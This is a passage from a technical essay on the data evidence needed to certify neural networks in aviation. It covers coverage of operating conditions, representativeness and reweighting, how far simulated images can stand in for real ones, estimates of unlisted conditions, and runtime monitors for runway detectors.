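| Altitude of the intruder relative to own aircraft | ±1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | ±3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | ±3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | 9 kinds | 9 | 1 |
| All combinations | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

Two constraints then reduced the 192,000 combinations to 76,416, a cut of 60.2%. The first removes aircraft too far apart in altitude to collide in the time left. A near mid-air collision here means passing within 100 feet vertically, and own aircraft can change altitude by at most 3,200 feet per minute. With time τ left, the largest altitude difference that still matters is

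*h*ₘₐₓ(τ) = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 3,200 ft/min × τ)

This reaches the full 1,500 feet at about 26 seconds. The second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

The group checked which combinations appeared in 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. The data covered 6,455 of the 192,000 possible combinations (3.36%), and 2,001 of the 76,416 that remained after the constraints were applied (2.62%). Coverage fell because the constraints removed more than two thirds of the covered combinations but only about 60% of all combinations. Low coverage is unsurprising, since the scenarios were originally created for a different purpose. The useful result is the list of 74,415 remaining combinations without data.

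Checking each input separately would have made coverage look much more complete. In the group's follow-up paper, which uses comparable simulation data but somewhat different ranges and bins, the data filled 90% of the bins for relative altitude, 64% for own vertical speed and 100% for time to closest approach.

### What justifies each cut

The altitude limit is the best justified, because it follows from how fast an aircraft can climb or descend. But it holds only if the intruder flies level. If both aircraft can change altitude at 3,200 feet per minute, they can close the gap twice as fast, and the full altitude range matters from about 13 seconds onwards instead of 26.

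Stefani and colleagues assume that the intruder flies level because it did so in the simulations, but the table of inputs allows it to climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute. Reducing its vertical speed to one bin therefore shrinks the ODD to fit the data, when the data should be checked against the ODD. They also drop the previous advice because it doesn't describe the geometry of the encounter. It is still an input, though, and the system might give good advice after "climb" and bad advice after "descend" in the same geometry. These two reductions remove 99.7% of the original combinations, far more than the constraints do. The simulations cover at most about 0.1% of the original 55 million combinations.

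The rule about diverging aircraft accounts for most of the 60% cut. The altitude limit alone removes about a fifth of the 192,000 combinations, and the divergence rule then removes half of the rest. Stefani and colleagues say that the reduced space omits no safety-relevant combination, but this is inconsistent with their own numbers. Suppose own aircraft is 50 feet below the intruder, descending at 100 feet per minute, with five seconds to closest approach. The rule removes this case because the aircraft are moving apart vertically, even though they will pass about 58 feet apart, well inside the 100-foot limit. Diverging encounters also matter because a faulty network could advise a pilot who is safely descending away from an intruder to climb back towards it.

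The first error is easy to fix by keeping every case in which the aircraft would pass within 100 feet. A reviewer should check whether each cut is based on physics, on the limits of the available data or on a judgement that the combination is harmless. Physical arguments are the easiest to check. A cut based on the limits of the available data should become a restriction on the system's use, and a judgement of harmlessness should be supported by some tests inside the removed region.

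The case study didn't use every part of the method. It had only five inputs, so there was no need to group them, and the researchers divided each input's range into bins of equal width instead of varying the width with criticality.

### From five numbers to a picture

VerticalCAS receives only five numbers, so little can vary once a tester has fixed each of them to within a narrow bin. The sign reader receives 49,152 numbers (128 × 128 pixels in three colours), and its six parameters describe only a few aspects of them. Two images in the same cell can differ in the lettering on the sign, the shadows across it and the vehicles behind it, so one data point is much weaker evidence about a cell of images than about a cell of flight states.

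Some of the method still applies. Geometry can rule out camera positions from which a sign would be outside the picture, as it ruled out the shortest distances for the runway detector. Place, date and time determine the position of the sun. But developers can't use an equation to prove that fog at dawn is harmless, so they would have to base most exclusions for a perception system on judgement. Stefani and colleagues limit the method to parameters that developers can put in order. Times of day can be converted to levels of illumination, and fog to visibility in metres, but three airports have no natural order and need separate treatment.

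From 2022 to 2024, Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the EU-funded MLEAP project for EASA, looking for methods that would work on several kinds of data. According to EASA's *MLEAP final report* (2024), they reviewed more than 80 references and identified over 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness, such as the intended level of autonomy and how developers label and sample the data. They tried the most promising methods on small datasets, then on larger ones, and then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and helping drones avoid collisions. The methods included measures of entropy (how varied the data are), counts of activated neurons and a risk-based approach.

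None of the methods measured completeness or representativeness directly, mostly because their inventors had designed them for something else. They also couldn't isolate the effect of even a few of the factors. The consortium got usable results for tables of numbers and for images, but not for numerical representations of speech. It dismissed few methods outright, and concluded that developers need to combine several and have experts interpret the results. It recommends using the ODD to decide what data to collect, and then using the trained network's behaviour to find what the dataset still lacks.

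An applicant who offers a single completeness score for a set of images is claiming more than the consortium could establish in two years of work with any tool it tried.

### Whether missing combinations predict errors

In conventional software, interactions among a few components cause nearly all failures, so a relatively small set of tests that covers every pair or triple of settings finds most faults. Cody and colleagues tested whether something similar holds for neural networks. They trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its region on a second network's map of similar images. They then split the rotated images into those whose pairs of factor values all occurred in the upright data and those with at least one new pair.

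| Rotation | Accuracy with no new pair | Accuracy with a new pair |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 21% | 9% |

At each angle, images with new pairs were harder, so developers can use a list of missing pairs to decide where to look for errors. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) also cites earlier work by Lanus and colleagues in which a dataset with greater coverage produced a better model.

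The overall coverage figure was a much poorer guide. At both 15° and 60°, 7% of the pairs in the rotated images were new, but accuracy was 95% at 15° and 27% at 60°. Rotation caused the errors, and it wasn't one of the four factors. The test worked because one of the four, a computed map of similar images, happened to reflect rotation. The other three did not, and when Cody and colleagues left the map out, coverage no longer correlated with error.

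Wiesbrock and Großmann are more sceptical. They took an object detector trained on the public dataset COCO and built test sets that covered all pairs, triples or quadruples of conditions. The detector's score didn't match its stated quality on any of these sets. Wiesbrock thinks this is because combinatorial testing gives rare and common conditions similar weight, so the score doesn't reflect how often each occurs in service. That is a good reason not to quote such a score as a failure rate, but testers can still use combinations to find gaps in the data.

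An average error rate can hide a failure in one group, as one of Wiesbrock's examples shows. A railway requires its obstacle detector to miss a person on the track in no more than one case in 100 million. The detector misses people with light skin in one case in ten billion and people with dark skin in two cases in 100 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, so the detector appears to pass even though it misses people with dark skin twice as often as allowed. Wiesbrock concludes that each group needs its own test. The same reasoning applies to a sign reader that is excellent in clear weather but poor in fog at dawn.

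### How many images one cell needs

A single image shows that a cell isn't empty, which is enough for finding gaps. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, ask for more. They set a minimum number *n* of examples for each type of driving scene *s* and define

coverage(*s*) = min(*n*, *c*(*s*)) / *n*,

where *c*(*s*) is the number of examples in the dataset. The choice of *n* largely decides the result. In their data from Singapore, the car was on a roundabout in 287 scenes. Taken as one type, roundabouts would have 100% coverage with *n* = 100 and 29% with *n* = 1,000.

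Braat and colleagues then checked whether the measure predicts errors. They reduced each scene's coverage score according to the scene's complexity, trained a network to plan a car's path using data from Singapore, and tested it on data from Boston. Scenes with higher scores had smaller errors, but the correlation was only about −0.1, so the score accounted for roughly 1% of the variation in error. The nine basic scene types may leave out much of what makes driving difficult, but whatever the reason, the result gives no basis for choosing *n*.

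A better way to set the number of images per cell is to start from the claim they have to support. To show with 95% confidence that a network is wrong on no more than 1% of images in a cell, a tester needs about 300 independent images from that cell, and the network must get all of them right. The sign reader's 1,080 cells would therefore need about 324,000 images.

Even this test would reject many good networks. One that is wrong on only 0.1% of images in every cell would still fail in about a quarter of the cells. To tolerate some errors, the tester can use a formula that Wiesbrock gives for the number of test cases:

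*n* ≥ [*z*₁√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*₂√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*)²

Here *p*₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate, *p* is the rate the developers expect, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ depend on the permitted risks of rejecting a good network and accepting a bad one. With *p*₀ = 1%, *p* = 0.5% and both risks at 5%, *n* is about 3,100. Wiesbrock applies the formula once to the whole ODD, with test cases drawn in realistic proportions. Applying it to every cell of the sign reader would require about 3.4 million images.

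Developers can use fewer images by testing full combinations only of the conditions they expect to interact. Fog obscures distant signs more than near ones, and low sun can turn fog into glare, so weather, time of day and distance should be tested in full combination. They form 48 triples, and 300 images of each would come to 14,400. The developers could spread airports, camera heights and offsets evenly across those images, which would also cover every permitted pair. The test would provide less detail about these other parameters, however. A fault that occurred only in fog at dawn in Boston, for example, would affect only about 100 of the 300 images in each of the three foggy dawn triples.

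## Whether the data match what the system will meet

If developers put the same number of test images in every cell of the sign reader's list, a quarter of the images would show snow, because snow is one of the four kinds of weather. In operation, snow might fall during 1% of uses. The dataset would be complete but not representative, because its proportions wouldn't match those expected in operation.

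A dataset that reproduces how often each condition occurs in operation, by contrast, contains few images of rare conditions. If 1% of its images show snow, a tester who wants 300 snow images has to collect 30,000 images in all. If one image in 1,000 shows snow at dawn, the tester has to collect 300,000 to get 300 of that combination.

EASA nevertheless asks for both properties. Its guidance describes representative data as sampled "uniformly (according to the right distribution)" and independently, which doesn't settle whether to sample evenly across the ODD or in proportion to how often each condition occurs in operation. The two methods give the same dataset only if every condition is equally common.

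Matching each condition separately isn't enough either, although the definition Cappi and colleagues use requires only that each parameter follow its specified distribution. Suppose 2% of approaches are foggy, 10% take place at dawn, and half of the foggy ones are at dawn. Foggy dawn approaches then make up 1% of all approaches. If a developer samples weather and time of day independently, each in the right proportions, foggy dawn approaches make up only 0.2% of the dataset, a fifth of their share in operation.

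### Converting a test result into an operational one

Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of images with snow and 0.1% of all others:

| Condition | Share of test images | Share of operation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 25% | 1% | 5% |
| No snow | 75% | 99% | 0.1% |

The raw test error is 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 0.1% = 1.325%. To estimate the error in operation, the tester weights each condition's error rate *e* by its share of operation *w*:

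operational error = Σ *w* × *e* = 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.149%

The raw figure is almost nine times too high. In a test set with too little snow, it would be too low.

This correction, called reweighting, lets one test set serve both purposes. With 10,000 independent images in the proportions above, the standard error of the reweighted estimate is 0.036 percentage points. A test set of the same size drawn in operational proportions would have a similar standard error, 0.039 percentage points. But it would contain only about 100 snow images, so the standard error of its estimate for snow would be 2.2 percentage points instead of 0.44.

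Reweighting requires knowing how often each condition occurs in operation. If the aircraft moves to a route where snow falls during 10% of uses, the operational error rate rises to 0.59%, though neither the network nor the test has changed. An applicant should therefore report the error rate for each condition as well as the average, so that each operator can apply its own weights.

The test images within each condition must also resemble the operational ones. If the test contains only light snow, and the network is wrong on 20% of images with the snow that aircraft meet in operation, the operational error is 0.299%, twice the estimate. Reweighting the conditions cannot correct this unless the developers record light and heavy snow separately.

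Every condition that occurs in operation needs enough test images. Reweighting can't supply a missing condition, and it magnifies chance errors in a scarce one. If a condition occurs in 20% of operation but in only 10 of 10,000 test images, reweighting makes each of those ten images count 200 times as much as in the raw average.

### Why training data may need a different mix

Training minimizes the total error over all images, so improving on a condition that makes up 1% of them reduces that total only slightly. Developers therefore often give rare conditions a larger share of the training data than they have in operation. They don't need to correct for this afterwards, because they judge the training mix by the network's results on a test set whose proportions they know.

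Training can even benefit from examples outside the ODD. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) compares two runway detectors. One was trained to find only runways for which the aircraft was inside the permitted approach cone, and the other was also trained to find runways for which the aircraft was just outside it. Of 8,178 runways in the latter group, the first detector found 57% and the second 95%. The second scored lower on the strict ODD (0.63 against 0.70, on a scale from 0 to 1), mainly because that score counts detections outside the ODD as false alarms. Whether the extra detections help depends on how the rest of the aircraft uses them.

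EASA's wording leaves room for such choices if the applicant states the intended distribution for each dataset in advance and gives a reason. Otherwise, a reviewer can't tell whether extra snow scenes were included deliberately or through a mistake in data collection.

### Using traffic records to choose camera positions

Developers can find out how often approaching aircraft are in different positions from ADS-B, a system through which most commercial aircraft regularly broadcast their positions. In 2021, Lindén, Tagebrand and colleagues used a public archive of these broadcasts to build a runway dataset, described in *Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection*. They began with aircraft within 9 nautical miles of a runway at Lisbon, then kept those below 10,000 feet that were descending at 500 feet per minute or more. They also removed points with anomalous heights and aircraft heading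 for other runways.

The group turned the records for January 2021 into camera positions in three ways:

- The continuous method fitted smooth curves for how the average and spread of aircraft positions changed with distance, then drew positions from normal distributions.
- The discrete method did the same separately for each nautical mile.
- The perturbation method picked a recorded position and moved it at random within a box 40 metres on each side.

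A fourth dataset used the recorded positions unchanged. Each dataset had 8,000 images from the X-Plane simulator, and the group tested the networks trained on them on positions recorded from February to April.

The choice of method made little difference. Networks did slightly better when the method spread positions more widely, which Lindén and colleagues take as a sign that variety matters in training. Changing the airport had a much larger effect than changing the method, time of day, cloud, pitch, roll or yaw. Networks trained on data from Lisbon did much worse at Paris-Orly, and their scores at Hamad International Airport in Qatar were a fraction of those at Lisbon. Closely copying the traffic at one airport therefore did little to improve the network's performance at another.

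Records also introduce errors into a dataset. Close to the runway, the average aircraft appeared to fly 8 metres to one side of the centreline, which the group attributes to an inaccurate centreline position. The normal distributions also placed aircraft on both sides of the approach at long distances, although the real aircraft had come from only one side. A filter that removes anomalous heights may also remove genuine but unusual approaches, when the crew might most need the system.

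ADS-B positions cover only part of the ODD. Lindén and colleagues fixed pitch and roll at zero, pointed every aircraft along the runway and set the time to 2 p.m. under a clear sky. Developers could match the time of each ADS-B record with airport weather reports to learn how often fog coincides with dawn or with a steep approach. EASA's guidance mentions weather data from a meteorological office as one possible external source.

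For LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues drew positions and angles uniformly from the permitted ranges, with ten images per runway in each of three distance segments. Their software also accepts recorded tracks. In the farthest segment, roll may be up to 30° either way, so about a third of the intended images there show the runway from an aircraft banked by more than 20°. Few airliners bank that steeply on a straight final approach. Uniform sampling is useful for training and for finding faults, but an average score on these images doesn't estimate performance in service.

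### Checking proportions before combinations

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Stefani and colleagues, describes a single process for representativeness and completeness. Developers first choose a target distribution for each parameter. They base it on real operational data if available, otherwise on representative simulations, then on an assumption from physics, and finally on expert judgement or existing standards. They record the reason for each choice, and flag a parameter as undefined if none of these sources is available.

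Next, Stefani and colleagues divide each parameter into bins, check that every bin contains data, and compare the proportions with the target. They check combinations of parameters for completeness only when the proportions are close enough. If either check fails, they add data and start again. They check the proportions first because adding data to correct them would also change which combinations are present.

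They compare proportions with two measures. If *P* is a bin's target share and *Q* its share of the data, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

*D* = Σ *P* ln(*P*/*Q*)

It is zero for a perfect match and rises steeply when the target expects data in a bin that has almost none. (For an empty bin, they replace *Q* with one in a million to keep the result finite.) The other measure, Cramér's *V*, comes from the chi-squared test, which EASA's guidance suggests for simple parameters:

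*V* = √(χ²/*n*) = √(Σ (*Q* − *P*)²/*P*)

The chi-squared test was useless on its own here because it finds even negligible differences significant when there are almost two million rows for each of the group's two collision-avoidance systems. Dividing the test statistic by the number of rows, *n*, removes this effect. Stefani and colleagues treat a KL divergence of 0.5 or more, or a *V* of 0.4 or more, as a failure.

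| Input | Bins with data | KL divergence | Published *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical system: relative altitude | 90% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.168 (good) |
| Vertical system: own vertical speed | 64% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.236 (moderate) |
| Vertical system: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| Horizontal system: distance to intruder | 100% | 0.024 (excellent) | 0.021 (excellent) |
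| Horizontal system: bearing | 99% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.278 (moderate) |
| Horizontal system: relative heading | 95% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.556 (fail) |

The bearing data fill 99% of the bins but are far from the target proportions, so checking only for empty bins would not have revealed the mismatch.

The milder ratings in the last column seem to come from a miscalculation. For two similar distributions, the KL divergence is about *V*²/2, so the value of 0.024 for distance implies a *V* of about 0.22, roughly ten times the published 0.021. The group would have got the smaller value if it had also divided χ² by 99, the number of bins minus one. If the same happened for relative altitude, the stated formula would give a *V* of about 1.7, and relative altitude would fail on both measures.

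A failure to match the target distribution may also mean that the target is wrong. Most of the data have altitude differences from the intruder of less than 500 feet, while the target is a broad normal distribution that extends to 2,800 feet. The group chose that target from expert judgement, and concedes that realistic encounters concentrate at small altitude differences. Recorded traffic would be a better reference. The process also compares one parameter at a time, so it would not detect a missing combination of conditions, such as fog at dawn.

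The two properties can still conflict under this process. In the group's earlier study of the vertical system, 74,415 combinations had no data. If developers added one row for each, the new rows would make up less than 4% of the enlarged dataset and hardly change its proportions. Adding 300 rows for each would take 22 million rows, 11 times as many as the original data, and the proportions would no longer match the target. Developers could avoid this by weighting the test results by the target distribution, instead of requiring the number of rows to match it.

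### What happens when simulated images replace real ones

Simulators can quickly fill gaps in a dataset. Bougacha and colleagues needed 15 to 40 hours of computing per image source to generate the images for LARD 2.0. EASA allows applicants to add synthetic data when real data are incomplete or unrepresentative, but it warns that comparing images by simple parameters such as altitude or brightness "might be too shallow", since nobody can list every possible background. A simulated image tagged as snow can match a real one on every listed parameter and still differ in texture, glare or the way the camera responds to light.

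Sometimes the condition itself is wrong. Lindén and colleagues had to drop rain from their study because the simulator rendered the wrong textures.

Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, tested the effect on real photographs. They trained the same type of detector on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports, on 10,000 X-Plane images from 199 airports, or on both. They then tested the detectors on 200 daytime and 200 night-time photographs from eight airports that were not in any training set. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more runways, raises fewer false alarms and draws more accurate boxes.

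| Training images | Real images by day | Real images by night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Simulated, half day and half night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both | 66.8 | 43.4 |

By day, training on simulated images worked about as well as training on real ones, but only with ten times as many images and airports. Adding the real images raised the score by nine points, so they contained something the simulated images lacked. At night, training with simulated images gave almost three times the score of training on real daytime images alone, but this was still 14 points below the day score. Chigot and colleagues had no detector trained on real night images, so they couldn't determine how much of this difference came from the simulator and how much from the difficulty of seeing a runway in the dark.

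The comparison also used only two hundred images from eight airports, which is too few to conclude much from a one-point difference. The labels came from GPS positions, and Chigot and colleagues acknowledge that poor calibration could make some of them wrong.

Simulated images helped less when the developers already had real images of the runway. Lindén and colleagues trained a detector on videos of landings at Stockholm Skavsta and tested it on other landings there. Training first on simulated images raised the average score from 78.5 to 79.5, which was not statistically significant. For car detection, the same approach gave small but statistically significant gains on two sets of real road images, from 45.4 to 47.2 and from 63.0 to 63.4.

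Simulators also differ from one another. LARD 2.0 contains about 110,000 images from five sources: three collections of satellite imagery and two flight simulators. The developers rendered the same list of aircraft positions in all five, so most differences between the results come from how each source draws the scene. A detector trained only on images from X-Plane, one of the flight simulators, did well on X-Plane images of new airports but poorly on the other four sources. Training on all five gave the best average result.

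A network's performance in one simulator is evidently a poor guide to its performance in another, so there is little reason to assume, without a test, that it will perform as well in the real world. This applies to the sign reader's second network, whose perfect score came from X-Plane images alone. The evidence doesn't show that X-Plane is a poor substitute for a camera, since Chigot and colleagues' X-Plane detector did reasonably well on real photographs, and Bougacha and colleagues published no scores on real images.

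Even careful quality control can change the proportions. Bougacha and colleagues planned about 30,000 images per source but kept between 18,000 and 26,000, discarding, among others, images whose camera position was inside a hill. This probably removed more images of airports in mountains than of airports on plains, so developers should recount the images for each condition after discarding the rejects.

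### The right output from different evidence

A network can give the same output for a real image and its simulated copy but rely on different parts of the scene in each. It might steer by the lane markings in one and by the edge of the sky in the other. A change in the sky could then make the two outputs differ.

*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) looked for such differences in three driving networks: one steers, one marks the drivable area and one finds lane lines. For each image, a program searched for a small change to the pixels that would shift the network's output by a set amount. The pixels that had to change most formed a map of the evidence the network depended on. The researchers then compared the map for each real road image with that for its synthetic counterpart.

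Safaei and colleagues did this for ten image generators. Neither a close resemblance to the real image nor a matching output reliably indicated that the evidence matched, because the correlations were weak at best and inconsistent. In a control experiment, the method detected a difference that they had planted and that the outputs did not reveal. The maps are noisy and depend on the search settings, and they offer the method as a diagnostic, not a safety certificate. They also tried to use the maps to improve the generators, but this gave no advantage on this benchmark.

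Making simulated images look more realistic can introduce new errors. Lindén and colleagues used a network to make simulated road scenes look like photographs, and some cars merged with the pavement. *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025) warns that this kind of translation can remove a pedestrian or shift a lane boundary. The label the simulator calculated before the change would then be wrong.

Measures of overall similarity can miss such problems. In *PASS*, a paper on a simulator for runway approaches, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that a low average distance between real and simulated images doesn't show that the simulator reproduces each kind of scene or covers the real variation. Their measure therefore compares real and simulated images separately for coastal, mountainous, desert and urban airports at each stage of the approach. They don't present it as a safety threshold.

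### What would let simulated images count towards certification

The case for simulation is strongest where real images are hardest to get. If a condition occurs in one approach in 10,000, an airline would need about three million approaches to photograph it 300 times, and some of the most important conditions are too dangerous to seek out. A simulator can produce 300 such images in minutes, with exact camera positions, and can add fog to a scene while keeping everything else the same. Chigot and colleagues' night results show that simulated images can prepare a network for real conditions even when its training data contain no real images of them. Authorities already give pilots credit for training in approved simulators.

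A pilot, however, has spent a lifetime looking at the real world, while a network may depend on details that no person would notice. The more serious difficulty concerns proof. Suppose that every real image has a simulated counterpart. Then

P(wrong on real) ≤ P(wrong on simulated) + P(wrong on real but right on simulated)

A tester can estimate the first term on the right as precisely as necessary with millions of simulated images, but the second term requires real images. To show with 95% confidence that the second term is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 real images with simulated counterparts, and the network must not be right in simulation and wrong in reality on any of them. However, 300 real images without an error would show with the same confidence, and without any simulation, that the real error rate is below 1%.

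So simulation reduces the number of real images needed for such a proof only if the tester assumes that a gap measured in some conditions also applies in others. For example, the developers might compare real and simulated images in light fog at ten airports, then rely on simulation alone for dense fog. Their evidence would be much stronger if they first used simulation to predict the network's error rate in several conditions that hadn't informed the simulator's design or adjustment, then confirmed those predictions with real images.

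The evidence needed depends on how the developers use the images:

| Use of simulated images | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Training a network | Good results on withheld real images |
| Finding possible faults | A real image that confirms the fault, where one can be obtained |
| Choosing between networks | The same ranking on real images |
| Estimating the error rate in a condition with some real images | Matched real and simulated images from that condition |
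| Estimating the error rate in a condition with no real images | Successful predictions in other conditions, accurate physical models, and a margin for error |

*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) deals with choosing between networks for inspection drones. It says developers have to demonstrate agreement between real and synthetic tests, and notes that agreement implies neither equal scores nor certification. A simulator that makes every image slightly too easy could still rank five networks correctly while understating the error rate of each.

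The labels and the camera model always need separate checks. Bougacha and colleagues found that a public database of runway corners was typically off by a few metres, which made the labels unusable, so they remeasured the corners in each of their five image sources. Developers would also need to reproduce the lens, exposure and noise of the aircraft's camera.

Current datasets contain too few real images to test a network against aviation's targets. The original LARD dataset (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2024) has over 17,000 synthetic images but just over 1,800 labelled images from real landings. Even if those real images were all independent and a network made no errors on them, they would show only that its error rate is below about 0.17%. The runway detector's limit is 0.01% per approach, so a certifier who accepts the developers' simulated estimate is relying mostly on the simulator.

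## Conditions that nobody wrote down

A dataset can cover every listed combination of conditions in the right proportions and still contain no example of the condition that makes the network fail. Coverage is measured against a list, and people write that list before they know which conditions the network will handle poorly. This is the hardest objection to coverage claims, because collecting more data for the listed conditions doesn't address it.

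### What the sign reader's table leaves out

The sign reader's table of data requirements does not cover night, glare, a dirty lens, or partly hidden or damaged signs. Night is the easiest omission to notice because the table already includes time of day. A reviewer who goes through the 24 hours will see the gap, and a night image would match none of the required values. The developers can then add night or forbid the system's use after dark.

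Glare, dirt, obstruction and damage are harder to notice because the table has no parameter for them. An image taken through a dirty lens still has an airport, weather, a time of day, a distance, a camera height and an offset, so it satisfies the table just as a clean image does. Under the method of Werner and colleagues, developers assume that an attribute missing from the tables doesn't affect the system, so an aircraft with a dirty lens is within the permitted conditions even though nobody decided that it should be.

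Images that share all six tags can still be very different inputs to the network. For example, two images could show the same sign at Boston from the same position, both at dusk in fair weather. In one, the sun is behind the camera and lights the sign evenly, but in the other it is just above the sign and washes out most of the red.

Adding tags helps only with factors that someone thinks of, and a network can depend on features that nobody would consider relevant. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Sufficiency of training data*, count a dataset as incomplete if the background of its images correlates inappropriately with the type of animal shown. Similarly, if most mandatory signs in the images stood on grass and most information signs on concrete, a network could learn to classify the ground. It would pass a test on images with the same pattern, and every requirement in the table would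 be met.

People also leave gaps in a dataset when they collect it in their usual way. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) plots the camera positions in a training set for a network that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway's centreline. Whoever collected the data had driven the aircraft down the runway in the typical way, so the set had no examples of an aircraft entering the runway halfway along.

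A second channel doesn't fill such gaps if its developers work from the same list. Suppose unlisted conditions occur in 0.1% of uses, and each of the sign reader's two networks then misses half the signs. Even if they miss signs independently within those conditions, both miss the sign in 0.025% of all uses. That is 25 times the target of 10⁻⁵ in the running example, and the monitor gives no warning because the two empty outputs agree.

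The two teams could still help by each drafting a list before seeing the other's. Both channels would then use the combined list. If one team lists 40 conditions, the other lists 35, and 28 appear on both lists, a method that ecologists use to count animals gives an estimated total of 40 × 35/28 = 50. The combined list has 47, so about three are missing. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes that the teams overlook conditions independently, and Knight and Leveson's programmers often made the same mistakes even though they worked separately.

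### Estimating how much is still unseen

Statisticians have a way to estimate the probability of something that has never happened in the data. It dates from the Second World War, when I. J. Good and Alan Turing were working on the Enigma cipher, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. Suppose that an airline records *n* landings and sorts them into kinds by their conditions, and let φ*ₖ* be the number of kinds that appear exactly *k* times. In the form given by *Strong Consistency of the Good-Turing Estimator*, the estimated probability that the next landing belongs to a kind seen exactly *k* times so far is

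(*k* + 1) φ*ₖ₊₁* / *n*

For kinds never seen, *k* is 0 and the estimate is φ₁/*n*, the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of landings. If 40 kinds appear exactly once in 10,000 landings, about 0.4% of future landings will involve a kind not yet seen.

Of the 10,000 recorded landings, 40 were of a kind that appears only once in the records. Each of those 40 was new compared with the other 9,999, so the next landing should have about a 0.4% chance of being of a new kind.

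This assumes that landings are independent and that future landings will come from the same distribution, and neither assumption is safe. If volcanic ash hangs over an airport for a day and affects 30 landings, it doesn't count as a kind of condition seen once, even though it was a single event. Counting days instead of landings would correct this. Records from April to September contain no evidence of snow, however many landings they cover.

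The estimate also depends on how finely the landings are divided into kinds. If the only kinds were the sign reader's 20 values, probably none would appear exactly once in 10,000 records, and the estimate would be zero. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows the effect in 1,533 five-second recordings from motion sensors that people wore during everyday activities. The recordings fell into 14 kinds by activity, 44 when the sensor's tilt was added, and 78 when the intensity of movement was added too. With each step, a larger share of the probability fell on kinds with too few examples.

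Pal and colleagues' headline figure of about 95% comes from a finer division of another set of recordings. It is the share belonging to kinds with fewer than five examples, not to kinds never seen. They calculated it from observed frequencies, which leave no probability for anything unseen, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) points out, so it measures how thinly the data cover the kinds already found.

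Even if every assumption holds, 0.4% is 400 times the target of 10⁻⁵. An unseen kind of landing isn't necessarily dangerous, so the system could still meet the target if it failed in no more than one in 400 of these landings. The best evidence of its failure rate on them is how the network did on the 40 kinds seen once, provided that none of those landings was in its training set. If it made no errors on them, its error rate on new kinds is below about 7.2% with 95% confidence. Multiplying this by 0.4% gives 0.029%, which is still 29 times the target. Testing 10,000 landings without a failure would give almost the same bound without sorting them into kinds.

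Bringing the estimate itself down to 10⁻⁵ would take a million landings with no more than ten kinds seen only once. The result is a total for all the missing kinds, so it doesn't show whether they include low sun, a broken sign or something else. Developers can use it to decide whether to keep collecting data, but not what to collect.

### Looking for factors that are not on the list

To find out what is missing, developers can run each image through a network that extracts its visual features, cluster images with similar features, and look for clusters with unusually many errors. A person then examines each of these clusters and tries to name what its images have in common.

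Suppose a network is wrong on 50 of 10,000 images, and 12 of those errors fall in one group of 40 images. If the errors were spread at random, the group would contain about 0.2 of them on average. If a reviewer finds that the sun is just above the sign in most of the 40 images, low sun becomes a candidate for the list. The team should then collect new images with and without low sun, because the group may share something else, such as a particular stretch of taxiway. An experiment by Cody and colleagues with rotated digits gives some reason to expect this to work. A computed map of similar images reflected the rotation, which nobody had listed as a factor.

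But clustering can only find factors that occur in the data. The images for the sign reader's two networks came mainly from flight simulators, and if nobody programmed dirt on the lens, analyzing those images won't reveal that dirt matters. The network that computes the features may also respond weakly to the same details that the sign reader's networks miss, which would scatter the difficult images over many groups.

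Programs that search for failures have a similar limit. SYSAI, the tool He and Schumann use, varies only the parameters that its users give it. It builds a statistical model of where a system behaves safely and chooses each new simulation to improve that model, especially near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. This saves a lot of time when each simulated run down the runway takes about three minutes.

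*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a search for "unknown/unsafe" scenarios. Software generates layouts of obstacles and narrow passages, and a simulator reports when the navigation software violates a safety limit. Because the layouts come from a fixed set of symbols and positions, the search can find dangerous arrangements that nobody had imagined, but not kinds of objects or lighting outside that set.

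### Detecting unfamiliar images in operation

If developers can't list every condition in advance, the aircraft could at least reject unfamiliar images. Runtime monitors are programs that check each image or output during operation. Dario and colleagues tested three kinds on a runway detector trained with images from LARD.

- The ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are inside the permitted landing cone, but not whether the weather is permitted.
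- The out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all the training images.
- The out-of-model-scope monitor looks inside the network. It compares the values in the last layer before the output with the ranges that occurred for correct detections in training, and rejects a detection that falls outside them.

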